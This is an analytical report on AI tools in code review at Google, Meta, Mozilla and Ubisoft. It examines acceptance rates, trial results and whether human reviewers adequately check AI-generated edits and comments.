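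The 7.5% figure also slightly overstates typical use. After V2 reached everyone, the weekly share of comments resolved with an applied edit ranged from 5.4% to 7.5%, so the average over those weeks must have been below 7.5%. The share had reached 9.4% during the trial with a smaller group. The share also varied by language, from 7.1% for Python to 9.5% for Java.

Google expected the assistant to save hundreds of thousands of hours a year. Frömmgen and Kharatyan announced a 12-week randomised experiment to measure its effect on productivity, but the 2024 paper reports how often people used the edits, not how many hours they saved. Alenezi points out that the 7.5% can't be read as a count of repairs without further evidence, and the 2024 paper doesn't report how many applied edits developers later had to correct.

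### The reviewer's preview as a check

Reviewers asked for the preview. The most frequent complaint during the V1 trial came from reviewers who disliked having a model interpret their comments for the author without showing them the result. Teaching was a particular concern because new engineers at Google learn local conventions from review, and reviewers wouldn't want a poor example attached to their advice.

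V2 requests an edit half a second after the reviewer begins to type and shows it beside the unfinished comment. If the reviewer rejects the edit, the author receives only the comment. The reviewer can also keep typing until a better edit appears. Frömmgen and colleagues observed reviewers rewording comments to get the edit they wanted, which may also make the comments clearer to the author.

Reviewers can spot an edit that addresses a different request more easily than the author can, because they know what they meant. At first, they approved only about half of the edits generated from their own comments. This is good evidence that many of them looked at the edits and were willing to reject them. It also suggests that V1 had been sending authors many edits that reviewers would have rejected.

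The other half is harder to interpret, because doing nothing counted as approval. If the reviewer ignored the edit, the author still received it with the label "Reviewed", so the label could mean that the reviewer had studied the edit, glanced at it or not noticed it. Frömmgen and colleagues don't separate deliberate approvals from inaction. By the time of the published totals, about two thirds of edits were reaching the author, up from one half. The edits may have improved, or reviewers may have paid less attention as the novelty wore off.

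The "Reviewed" label shouldn't be taken to mean that the reviewer confirmed the edit was what the author would have written. As a rough calculation, if V2's edits had exactly the 40% precision that Google tuned it for, about 29 of the 49 edits per 100 comments would have differed from what authors would have written. Only 16 edits dropped out at the reviewer's step, so at least 13 of the differing edits would have gone through. This isn't an estimate of faulty code, because many of those edits may have been good alternatives and the filters may have raised the true precision.

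The assistant originally waited a second and a half after the reviewer started typing, and many edits arrived after the reviewer had moved on to the next comment. Google cut the delay to half a second and sped up the model. Reviewers then previewed 12% more edits and authors' acceptance improved by 18%, but the load on the servers doubled.

Even an attentive reviewer mainly checks whether the edit matches his request. He might ask for an error when a quantity isn't positive, and the model might produce the `if n < 0` test from the earlier example, which misses zero. The edit looks like what he asked for, so he does nothing. The author sees a colleague's comment with an edit marked "Reviewed" and applies it. Each could reasonably suppose that the other had considered zero. The preview makes the edit look approved by a colleague, but it doesn't require anyone to run it.

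Sometimes the reviewer doesn't have a complete request to compare the edit with. Users were delighted when they typed something like "there is a library for" and the assistant supplied the library they had forgotten. This saves a search, but the model is then providing part of the advice as well as the code, and a reviewer who has forgotten the library can't rely on memory to check the model's choice.

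If reviewers had to click to approve an edit, their silence would no longer be ambiguous, but they could still click without checking. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes "approval fatigue" in her team at Google's Office of the CTO, where developers got so many small requests from AI agents that they began to click "Approve" by reflex. This is one team's experience with a different kind of tool, but it suggests that click counts would need to be backed by other evidence, such as how long the edit was on screen or whether reviewers catch deliberately planted faults. The preview also takes up reviewers' time. Google didn't report how much, but *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* found that showing patches to reviewers at Meta slowed their reviews.

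### From review comments to edits on request

Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) report in *AI in software engineering at Google* that, by June 2024, code authors were addressing more than 8% of review comments with AI help. They also remark that AI suggestions increasingly turn the author of code into a reviewer of it. Google balances the value of suggestions against the effort of checking them mainly by setting targets for acceptance rates, although wrong edits that developers accept also count towards those targets.

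Google later applied a similar training method to Transform Code, a feature of its code editor. The developer selects some code and types a short instruction, such as "add tests", and a Gemini model proposes the edit. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 68% for suggestions that developers had asked for and were waiting to see. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 7.5%, which is a share of all human review comments, including those for which the model offered nothing. V2's 70% of previewed edits is a closer comparison, and the two rates are similar.

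Google had trained the newer tool on finished code that had passed review, but developers were using it on half-written code. As a result, it fixed unrelated typos and deleted work in progress. Volunteers who had rejected an edit recorded what they wanted instead, and further training on about 400 of these corrections raised the acceptance rate from 55% to 63% in a randomised experiment.

Another experiment changed only how the editor displayed the edits. The new display highlighted fewer words and marked moved lines as moved instead of as a deletion and an addition. Developers spent 7% less time reviewing and accepted 2.2% more suggestions, or 4.5% more when the edit was large. Acceptance thus depends partly on how easy an edit is to read. The experiment didn't test whether developers caught as many mistakes with the new display.

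To measure Transform Code's effect on productivity, Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that users submitted 17.5% more changelists a month. Developers chose whether to use the tool, and some could have started because they were in a busy phase of coding, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, colleagues also have more changelists to review.

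Google software engineers complained about the effort of verification in all ten uses of AI covered by Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions*, including code review. The paper analyses 1,110 written answers from a survey Google ran in the third quarter of 2025. Time saved on writing often went into checking, and an author who quickly generated a large change passed much of the work to the reviewer. One engineer wrote that reviewing another person's code is "so much harder than writing it". Because the answers were open-ended, they show what engineers found worth mentioning but not how much time they lost.

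AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. When Google designed the comment assistant, code authors had usually typed the code themselves and could judge an edit against their own understanding of it. An author who has only read the code has less basis for judging an edit, so the reviewer's check, or a test, matters more.

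### When the model writes the comment

AutoCommenter, Google's tool for enforcing coding practices, generates the review comments itself. Its model outputs a location in the file and a link to the guideline that the code breaks. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* reports that Google at first required a confidence of 0.98, then sampled the predictions it had withheld and found about 80% of them correct. The model's confidence was higher for some guidelines than others regardless of whether it was right, so the team gave each guideline its own threshold. It also dropped comments on lines the author hadn't changed, which would have been 80% of the total. Only 54% of the comments that drew feedback drew favourable feedback. Fifteen developers from other teams rated a sample of comments and found recurring problems, including disputed rules and correct but petty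 remarks about missing full stops. Google stopped the tool from commenting on 22 guidelines, rewrote its summaries of the others and reached its target of 80% favourable feedback. In a randomised experiment that gave the tool to about half of all developers, it had no detectable effect on the length of reviews or the time developers spent on them, though coding became slightly faster.

Feedback clicks are an even weaker guide to a more recent tool, Auto-Diagnose. It reads the logs of failed integration tests, which check whether the parts of a system work together, and posts the likely cause in the review. In *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 71 diagnoses and judged 64 correct. In the other seven cases, a crash had prevented the system from saving the logs that the model needed. Google then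 ran the tool 224,782 times and received 517 feedback clicks, about one for every 435 runs. Only 5.8% of the clicks were "Not helpful", well under the 10% limit that Google generally sets for tools that post in reviews. But 436 of the clicks were reviewers pressing "Please fix" to make the author act on the diagnosis. Of the 81 clicks from code authors, who had to use the diagnosis, 30 (37%) were unfavourable. The experts' ratings are much better evidence of accuracy than either percentage. One developer said the tool should also "give me the fix".

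Google has also built Sashiko, an AI reviewer for code outside the company. It examines patches, or proposed changes, that programmers send to the public mailing lists of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel accepts more than 85,000 changes a year. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that code review, not the writing of code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel*, explains that Sashiko uses Gemini models to look for possible bugs and then, separately, to test whether the surrounding code supports each suspicion. Sashiko thus finds problems and first checks them by machine, before the kernel's maintainers review the patch, whereas with the comment assistant a human reviewer found the problem and had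 a chance to check the machine's answer.

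## Meta: a randomised trial of who should see AI patches

Google shows generated edits to reviewers first. Meta tested a similar tool, MetaMateCR, in two randomised trials in late 2024 and decided to show the edits mainly to authors, because reviewers had spent extra time checking them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes the tool. As at Google, a human reviewer writes the comment and the model supplies only the fix, which Meta calls a patch.

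### From a comment to a patch with line numbers

For each comment, the model receives the source file, the text of the comment and the lines it refers to. It returns new code along with the line numbers where that code belongs, and the system applies this to the file. For the online shop, a request to give the discount on orders of exactly 50 might produce this patch:

```
- 3      if total > 50:
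+ 3      if total >= 50:
```

Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues proposed this "line diff" format in *OctoPack* (2023). An ordinary diff repeats several unchanged lines around the edit, and leaving them out made the diff 70% shorter in their example. They also numbered the lines of code they gave their model, so it could copy a line number instead of counting lines.

The format handles insertions badly because an added line shifts the line numbers below it, and a later edit may then overwrite the wrong code. For 99.5% of test comments, Meta's best model produced a patch that the system could apply, so mismatched numbers rarely stopped a patch from being applied, although a patch can still go into the wrong place without causing an error.

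### 64,000 pairs of comment and patch

Meta began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was then among the best at coding but had not been trained on Meta's internal code. In one case, a reviewer asked the author to set a value in a lookup table if it was missing. GPT-4o's patch worked, but it used an outdated PHP function. Meta's engineers use a faster one from Hack, the company's descendant of PHP.

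The team took Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta had released publicly, and trained it further on internal code. It then trained the model on pairs of a human reviewer's comment and the patch an engineer had pushed in response, and called the result SmallLSFT. To select the pairs, two experts examined 5,000 from diffs that had passed their automated checks. They checked whether the comment called for a code change, whether its instruction was clear and whether the patch carried it out. Engineers often answer several comments at once, so the experts also had to separate out the code that belonged to each comment. They kept 2,900 pairs.

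About seven contract workers at a time then spent 14 weeks labelling more pairs, which brought the total to 18,000. The team also trained a smaller Llama model on 7,500 of the labelled pairs to tell good ones from bad. This classifier supplied another 46,000 pairs in less than a day, and Meta trained its best model, LargeLSFT, on all 64,000.

In a test on 700 labelled pairs, people had approved 88% of those the classifier accepted. If that rate held for the rest, a person would have rejected about 5,500 of the 46,000 machine-selected pairs. The team judged that a larger dataset would make up for a slight drop in quality.

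### Which comments got a patch

GPT-4o first sorts comments into those that call for a code change, which Meta calls actionable, and those that don't, such as questions. On 240 labelled comments, it found 92% of the actionable ones, but 19% of the comments it marked as actionable were not. MetaMateCR then tries to build the program with each patch and runs linters (static analysers) and tests. It shows patches that pass all of these checks or that the reviewer has explicitly approved.

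Meta counts a patch as applied if the author accepts it with a click, or if the same code appears at the same line numbers in the final version. The team added the second rule after discovering that developers often copied patches into their own editors. The count still excludes patches that authors reworked, such as by renaming a variable.

### The two trials

Meta called these safety trials, by analogy with medicine. The aim was to find out whether the patches had harmful side effects, and the team defined harm as slower reviews. It tracked three measures:

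- *Time in review*: how long a diff waits for reviewers or is under active review, leaving out the time the author spends reworking it
- *Time spent*: how long reviewers look at the diff on its review page
- *Wall-clock time*: how long it takes from publication until the diff closes, including the author's fixes

Both trials compared a control group without AI patches to a test group with patches from GPT-4o. In the first, from 17 October to 21 November 2024, reviewers and authors both saw the patches. In the second, which began the next day and ran for about four weeks, authors saw them as before, but reviewers had to click to expand them.

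| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches open to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time spent | +6.7% (p far below 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Wall-clock time | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the patches had no effect, so the first two increases in the first trial are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's text gives the increase in time spent as 5.5%, with the same p-value as time in review, but its results table gives 6.7%. The 5.5% looks like a copying error, and the table is more likely to be right.

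The added time per diff was small. Reviews at Meta take a median of 2.5 hours, and 5.5% of that is about eight minutes. A reviewer who would otherwise have spent ten minutes looking at a diff would have spent another 40 seconds on it. But Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of diffs a day, and 40 seconds on each of 30,000 diffs adds up to more than 300 hours.

After the first trial, the team withdrew the tool and looked for the cause. Reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if reviewers only viewed them without approving or rejecting any. Engineers reported that they felt obliged to vet each patch before accepting the diff, so they were checking the AI's response to their own comments as well as the author's code.

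Reviewers also seem to put more effort into reviewing entire pull requests written by AI. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request. Neither study was randomised, so Meta's first trial is better evidence that the AI code itself caused the extra work.

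### How firm the result is

Meta's paper doesn't give the number of diffs or engineers in either trial, or say whether the team randomised diffs, authors or reviewers. In earlier experiments at the company, described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomised 82,000 diffs in one experiment, and 28,000 and 12,500 authors in two others. The unit of randomisation matters because one reviewer handles diffs from many authors. If Meta randomised by diff or author, the same reviewer could have seen AI patches on one diff and none on the next, and carried over habits from the first.

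The published p-values allow a rough calculation of the uncertainty. For time in review, the first trial is consistent with an increase of about 0.6% to 10.4%, and the second with anything between a 4% decrease and a 5% increase. For time spent, the second trial's range extends to an increase of almost 7%, which includes the 6.7% measured in the first. So the second trial detected no slowdown, but it couldn't rule out one nearly as large as the first trial measured.

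Meta also did not randomise reviewers between open and collapsed patches. Each trial compared one of these designs against showing no patches, and by the same rough calculation the gap between the two results could be due to chance. Collapsing the patches probably helped, but the evidence for this depends heavily on what engineers told the team and on the finding that more patches meant longer reviews.

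### Wasted effort or a second check

Meta's team concluded that reviewers should probably not be responsible for fixing authors' code, especially as experienced reviewers already have heavy workloads. The trials give this view some support. In the first trial, authors applied only about a fifth of the patches the tool showed, so reviewers who vetted every patch spent most of that effort on code that nobody used. Authors also applied patches for about the same share of actionable comments whether or not reviewers saw the patches (10.7% in the first trial and 10.5% in the second). Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* likewise named moving the burden of review to an earlier stage of the work as one of the most useful ways of coping with AI-generated code.

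But the extra time may have gone into a useful check. Suppose the model had generated `if total > 49:` in response to the request about the discount. This works in tests with whole numbers, where an order of exactly 50 gets its discount, but it also wrongly discounts an order of 49.50. The reviewer raised the matter and may know that the shop's prices include pence, so they have a fair chance of noticing the error, while the pull request's author, working through a dozen comments and seeing the tests pass, may miss it.

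Similar acceptance rates in the two trials can't settle this, because the number of faulty patches applied could have doubled without changing the rate.

In other work to speed up reviews, Meta tracked "Eyeball Time", the time reviewers spend looking at code, in case they began approving diffs without reading them properly (Meta, 2022). Rigby and colleagues monitored time spent for the same reason, so a fall would have been the warning sign. In the MetaMateCR trials, the team looked for a rise instead. A 6.7% increase in reading time is wasted if reviewers find nothing, but it may be worthwhile if it keeps a fault out of the product.

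A reviewer can still read a collapsed patch after the author applies it, because it becomes part of a new version of the diff. Checking at that stage is more efficient, since the reviewer reads only the patches that authors use. But the reviewer may not check the patch if they have already accepted the diff. Meta's review site is Phabricator, and in the open-source version an accepted diff stays accepted by default when its author updates it. Phabricator's *Differential User Guide* defends this default by arguing that authors would otherwise put off small corrections to avoid waiting for another review. Under that setting, a reviewer could accept the shop's diff with a remark about the discount, and the author could apply the faulty patch and merge it without anyone else reading it. The MetaMateCR paper doesn't say which setting Meta uses.

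Authors who check patches alone may have more trouble with complicated ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, and labelling the revision as human or AI work made no detectable difference. MetaMateCR shows minor edits in full but abbreviates larger ones until somebody opens them, so authors have to open the patches they are perhaps most likely to misjudge before they can see them in full.

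The trials measured reviewing time and how many patches authors applied. They did not measure faults in the applied patches, later reverts or whether authors tested a patch before accepting it. The automated checks would have caught only some of the errors.

The results support collapsing patches to save reviewers' time, but they do not show whether collapsing them let more faulty code through. Counting reverts in the randomised groups could have helped answer this. Meta records reverts, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) uses them to evaluate automatic approval of low-risk changes. However, reverts are a late and incomplete sign of faults, and a trial might need many diffs to detect a difference.

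### From exact match to use

Before releasing a model, the team tested it on 206 pairs of comment and patch that senior engineers had selected. A patch counted as an exact match only if it produced a file identical to the human author's. GPT-4o produced exact matches for 122 pairs (59%), SmallLSFT for 130 (63%) and LargeLSFT for 140 (68%).

In production, authors applied far fewer patches. Meta published applied patches as a share of actionable comments and as a share of patches shown. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of patches that the tool must have shown:

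| Model | Exact match offline | Patches shown per 100 actionable comments | Patches applied per 100 actionable comments | Applied share of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (second trial) | 59% | 50 | 10.5 | 21% |
| SmallLSFT | 63% | 59 | 16.1 | 28% |
| LargeLSFT | 68% | 69 | 19.7 | 29% |

As in Google's tests, requiring an exact match excludes alternatives that work equally well. For that reason alone, one would expect authors to find more than 68% of LargeLSFT's patches usable, so the 19.7% looks surprisingly low.

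Much of the gap comes from the choice of comments. The offline test included only comments with a clear instruction that an author had followed successfully. In production, some comments are vague, and some that GPT-4o marks as actionable don't call for a change. An author may also disagree with the reviewer, or may have typed the fix before the patch appears. Even with LargeLSFT, about 31 of every 100 actionable comments led to no visible patch. Meta also misses some uses of its patches when authors rework the code, so the true figure is somewhat above 19.7%.

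LargeLSFT's advantage over SmallLSFT also came mostly from showing more patches. Authors applied nearly the same share of the patches they saw from each model, and the difference between 27.6% and 28.7% could be chance (p = 0.054). The reported rates imply that LargeLSFT showed about ten more patches per 100 actionable comments, although the team suspected that the two models had shown patches on a similar number of diffs. At SmallLSFT's acceptance rate, those extra patches would account for nearly 3 points of LargeLSFT's 3.6-point advantage.

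These comparisons between models are weaker evidence than the trials because they had no control group. Meta gave all its engineers SmallLSFT from 18 December 2024 to 14 January 2025 and LargeLSFT from 1 February to 2 March, so some of the rise could reflect the holidays or engineers getting used to the tool. The team monitored review times during both releases and saw no slowdown, but that was also a comparison over time.

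The paper compares LargeLSFT's 19.7% with about 15% for Google's assistant, without claiming a better result. The two rates have different denominators. Google's is a share of edits for which its model's confidence was high enough, while Meta's is a share of comments that a classifier flagged as needing a code change. Meta gives no equivalent of Google's 7.5% of all human comments because it doesn't report how many comments its classifier excluded.

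Even the size of the improvement over GPT-4o is uncertain, because the paper gives inconsistent baselines. In the introduction, authors accept GPT-4o's patches 13% of the time, and LargeLSFT leads by 6.6 points. In the results, GPT-4o's rate is 10.7% in one trial and 10.5% in the other, and LargeLSFT's lead is 9.2 points. The introduction also gives SmallLSFT a 1.25-point lead over GPT-4o, which would imply a baseline of nearly 15%. The 10.5% and 10.7% figures are the most credible, since they come from identified trials and the team used them in its statistical tests.

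## Reviewers given an AI draft: an experiment with 29 developers and a trial at Mozilla and Ubisoft

In two studies from 2024, a model wrote review comments and a human reviewer decided which ones the author should see, whereas at Google and Meta the reviewer wrote the comment and a model supplied the fix. Reviewers in a laboratory experiment kept 89% of the problems the model raised. In a trial during everyday work at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the games company Ubisoft, reviewers posted about 8% of the model's comments. Both studies used OpenAI models that are now far out of date, so they are a poor guide to the quality of today's AI comments and are more useful today as evidence of how people handle them. The researchers in the laboratory experiment had hidden faults in the code, so they could also count how many each reviewer missed, which Meta's trials did not measure.

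### Three ways to start a review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses. The six programs each had a Java and a Python version of between 75 and 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 faults across the twelve versions and avoided any that would make a program crash. About 70% made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating a condition. The rest made it behave wrongly, as when a number converter used base 8 after the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

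The developers had 11 years of programming experience on average. The plan was for each of them to do three reviews in a code editor, one under each of these conditions:

- *No draft*: the developer wrote the review from scratch.
- *ChatGPT's draft*: the researchers gave the program to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and asked for a detailed review. The developer opened the code with ChatGPT's comments already in place and could keep, reword or delete them and add others.
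- *Complete draft*: the researchers themselves wrote a review that named every planted fault and nothing else. They had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

Tufano and colleagues used the complete draft to simulate an AI reviewer better than any that existed, to see whether people would trust it and finish sooner. Some developers did only one or two reviews, so the analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition, with the same set of programs in each. The table gives averages per review, except for the share of planted faults, which is a median. An "issue" is one problem, and a single comment can raise several.

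| | No draft | ChatGPT's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues the reviewer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the reviewer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Reviews with a draft took about 15 minutes longer on average, but the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that drafts slow reviewers down, but it gives no sign that they save time either, even when the draft contained no mistakes. Reviewers couldn't know that it contained none, so they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Their average confidence in the result, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.5 without a draft,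 3.7 with ChatGPT's and 3.8 with the complete one, and these differences could also be due to chance.

Unzicker, Mehler and colleagues (2024) got a more favourable result the same year in *All Eyes on the Reviewer*, an online experiment with 123 software developers. They found that AI help made developers more efficient and effective when reviewing complex code, and reduced their mental workload. Tufano and colleagues had deliberately chosen programs that any experienced developer could follow, which may have left the AI less to contribute.

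### How many of the kept issues were wrong?

The 89% is probably an average of the reviewers' individual percentages. Dividing the average number of issues kept by the average number in the draft gives 81%, so reviewers seem to have cut a larger share of the issues from longer drafts.

Either figure is evidence of over-trust only to the extent that the kept issues were wrong, and Tufano and colleagues don't report how many were. They asked two outside developers to rate how serious the issues were, from 1 (the author needn't fix it before approval) to 3 (the author must). The planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without a draft 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues 1.6. From these ratings, they concluded that ChatGPT's draft led reviewers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. However, the scale had no rating for false issues, so a mistaken comment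 could have received the same 1 as a petty one.

In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 179 open-source pull requests. Of the issues it raised that human reviewers had not, they judged about 40% meaningful. If the laboratory drafts were similar, developers who kept more than 80% of the issues in them must have kept many of little value. Those issues weren't necessarily false, though, and the laboratory programs were short enough for ChatGPT to see in full, which should have helped it avoid errors.

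The edits hint that reviewers used some judgement. They kept practically all the comments in the complete draft, which were all correct, but removed an average of 1.7 issues from ChatGPT's drafts. If ChatGPT made three false claims per draft, reviewers must have left in at least one on average. If it made only one, they may have caught it every time. The researchers could have measured how often reviewers caught false comments by adding a few to the complete draft, but they planted errors only in the code.

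### Faults the draft didn't mention

Developers commented on fewer different lines of code when they were given a draft. The total was 484 across all 24 reviews without a draft, 371 with ChatGPT's draft and 407 with the complete draft. In the Java version of the number converter, three developers working without a draft raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three developers who started from ChatGPT's draft raised three such issues. As evidence of where reviewers looked, these counts don't depend on how many comments were wrong.

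The narrowing came from different reviewers choosing the same lines. Individual reviewers commented on about the same number of lines in all three conditions. Some of the overlap was inevitable, because two people who keep the same comment have commented on the same line. But a team that asks two colleagues to review a pull request hopes that the second will notice what the first overlooked, and that is less likely if both begin with the same draft. Tufano and colleagues recorded comments, not eye movements, so they can't tell whether a reviewer skipped a line or read it and found nothing to report.

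The planted faults can also be used to look for errors of omission. ChatGPT's drafts identified 42% of them on average, and reviewers who started from those drafts ended up with a median of 50%, the same as people who had no help. So they added very few of the faults that ChatGPT had missed. If a program had 100 planted faults and the draft identified 42, a reviewer who kept those and found half of the remaining 58, as people did when working alone, would have reached 71 instead of 50. The shortfall of 21 may have arisen because reviewers looked mainly at the parts of the code that the draft discussed.

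The result could also have occurred without reduced attention. If ChatGPT found only the easy faults, which reviewers would have found anyway, we would expect 50 even from reviewers who searched as carefully as before. How far this explains the result depends on how often ChatGPT and people notice the same faults. In the 179 open-source pull requests, ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made, which suggests that the overlap is usually small and that reduced attention did play a part. The overlap may be larger for planted faults, though, because each was definite enough for somebody to think of planting it.

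The experiment was also small, so its finding of "no more high-severity issues" doesn't rule out a useful improvement. By a rough calculation from the published regression, the result is consistent with ChatGPT's draft lowering the share of planted faults that reviewers found to about a third, or raising it to about two thirds.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, take the experiment to suggest that automated support can draw attention to the easier problems. That is a fair reading as long as it doesn't imply that reviewers stopped searching. Reviewers with the complete draft added 5.6 issues of their own. Those without a draft reported 7.7, but roughly two of these would have been planted faults that the complete draft already listed. Without those faults, the count is about 5.7, nearly the same as for reviewers with the complete draft.

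Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the reviewer has finished a manual one. This keeps the reviewer's own search independent, but the team can't expect to save time. Developers may also dislike the arrangement. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, with two versions of an AI assistant. One presented its review at the start and the other waited for the developer's questions. Developers generally preferred the first, which is more likely to steer their attention, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was.

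### RevMate in everyday reviews

The trial at Mozilla and Ubisoft tested the RevMate assistant on real pull requests, which both organisations call patches (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, 2024). When a reviewer opened a pull request, GPT-4o first summarised the change. In one version of RevMate, the model could then request extra code, such as the definition of a function that the change used. The other version gave the model past review comments on similar code as examples. After the model wrote its comments, RevMate then prompted it to discard any that were inconsistent with the code, merely descriptive or full of praise.

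Each surviving comment appeared in a box with one button to add it to the review and another to ignore it. Reviewers who ignored a comment were asked to choose a reason. At Mozilla, RevMate posted the accepted comments under its own name once the reviewer had judged every comment. At Ubisoft, reviewers had to click a star beside the line to read the comment. They could leave comments unjudged, and they posted the ones they accepted under their own names.

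Over five weeks at Mozilla and six at Ubisoft, 59 reviewers used RevMate in 587 reviews. They dealt with its comments like this:

| What the reviewer decided | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
| Posted it, edited or not | 34 | 85 |
| Ignored it, but found it a useful tip for reviewing | 39 | 94 |
| Ignored it, but thought it useful for the developer | 23 | 156 |
| Ignored it as trivial | 151 | 178 |
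| Ignored it as incorrect | 142 | 184 |
| Ignored it for another reason | 29 | 78 |
| Opened it and gave no verdict | not possible | 410 |
| Wasn't sure | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 426 | 1,218 |

Excluding "not sure" answers, Olewicki and colleagues report that reviewers accepted 8.1% of comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. Reviewers marked another 14.6% of all comments at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as valuable without posting them. The gap between the two acceptance rates would be wider if Ubisoft's rate did not count the 410 comments without a verdict as rejected. Ubisoft's reviewers accepted 11% of the comments they judged and called 24% incorrect. Mozilla's reviewers called 34% incorrect. These are the reviewers' own opinions, and nobody checked whether the comments they rejected were wrong or the ones they posted were right.

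Reviewers accepted about 18% of comments that proposed refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and about 5% of functional comments, which concerned the program's behaviour. A model sorted the comments into these categories, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human sorters, but the gap is large and appeared at both organisations. Functional comments probably take more knowledge of the program to judge. A reviewer can usually tell from a few lines whether a variable has a confusing name. But if a comment said that `order_total` in the online shop should reject negative prices, the reviewer would need to know whether another part of the program already rules them out, and the model's input may not have included that part. Requests for this kind of validation were the largest group of functional comments.

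RevMate's instructions were to focus on possible bugs, and at least four fifths of its comments were functional. Reviewers rejected most of these, but because there were so many, they still posted more functional comments (about 68) than refactoring ones (about 44).

At Ubisoft, reviewers accepted more comments from the version of RevMate that they also more often called incorrect, so acceptance should not be treated as a measure of accuracy. They accepted 8.9% of comments from the version that had seen past comments and 5.3% from the version that could request more code. They called 21.7% of the first version's comments incorrect, compared with 8.0% of the second's. Olewicki and colleagues suspect that the examples led the model to write the sort of comment reviewers were used to posting.

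### Forty-three seconds per review

Ubisoft's version recorded when a reviewer opened each comment and when they judged it. The median time between the two was 27.6 seconds for accepted comments and 16 seconds for the others, and the median total per review was 43 seconds. These times included any moments when the reviewer turned to something else, so the typical time spent on a comment was, if anything, shorter. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey at the end, 24 said that RevMate slowed them down at least a little, and 23 said they would use such a tool at least sometimes after the study. One found reviewing a bit slower but wrote that "my reviews are actually better now that I use the tool".

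In sixteen seconds a reviewer can recognise a trivial remark but can rarely trace a value through several files or run a test, so reviewers must have based many of their decisions on what they already knew. That may be adequate for people who had worked at their organisation for about eight years on average. Accepted comments took longer partly because some needed editing. Reviewers posted 82 of the 119 as written and shortened 25.

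Code authors treated the accepted AI comments much like comments from colleagues. At Ubisoft, the commented line changed in a later version for 62.3% of the 69 accepted comments, compared with 64.3% of ordinary human comments. Only 23.2% of the AI comments got a reply, compared with 33.9% of the human ones. But reviewers had picked out these few comments. Each comment also carried the reviewer's name, so authors may have been responding to a colleague's authority as much as to what the model had written.

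### Why 89% in one study and 8% in the other

Much of the gap arises because the two groups of reviewers were answering different questions. Developers in the laboratory could keep any issue that seemed valid, while RevMate's users had to decide whether a comment was worth sending to a colleague, and they rejected many that they didn't consider wrong. Adding the valuable and trivial comments among those rejected to the ones they posted gives 59% of the judged comments at Mozilla and 66% at Ubisoft. These figures are more comparable with the laboratory's 81% or 89%, and they remove most of the difference.

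The laboratory setup also favoured acceptance, because ChatGPT's comments were already in the review and a developer who did nothing kept them. Similarly, an edit at Google went through to the author if the reviewer did nothing. With RevMate, a comment reached the author only if the reviewer clicked to add it. Reviewers at Ubisoft gave no verdict on 410 comments, so those comments never reached the author. If they had counted as accepted, as they would have in the laboratory, Ubisoft's acceptance rate would have been about 42%.

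The two studies also used different kinds of code. The laboratory programs were short, self-contained and full of planted faults, so a general remark about them had a good chance of being true. The developers had never seen the programs before and had no inside knowledge against which to check a plausible comment. RevMate reviewed small parts of large, mature projects, and its users knew facts about those projects that the model lacked.

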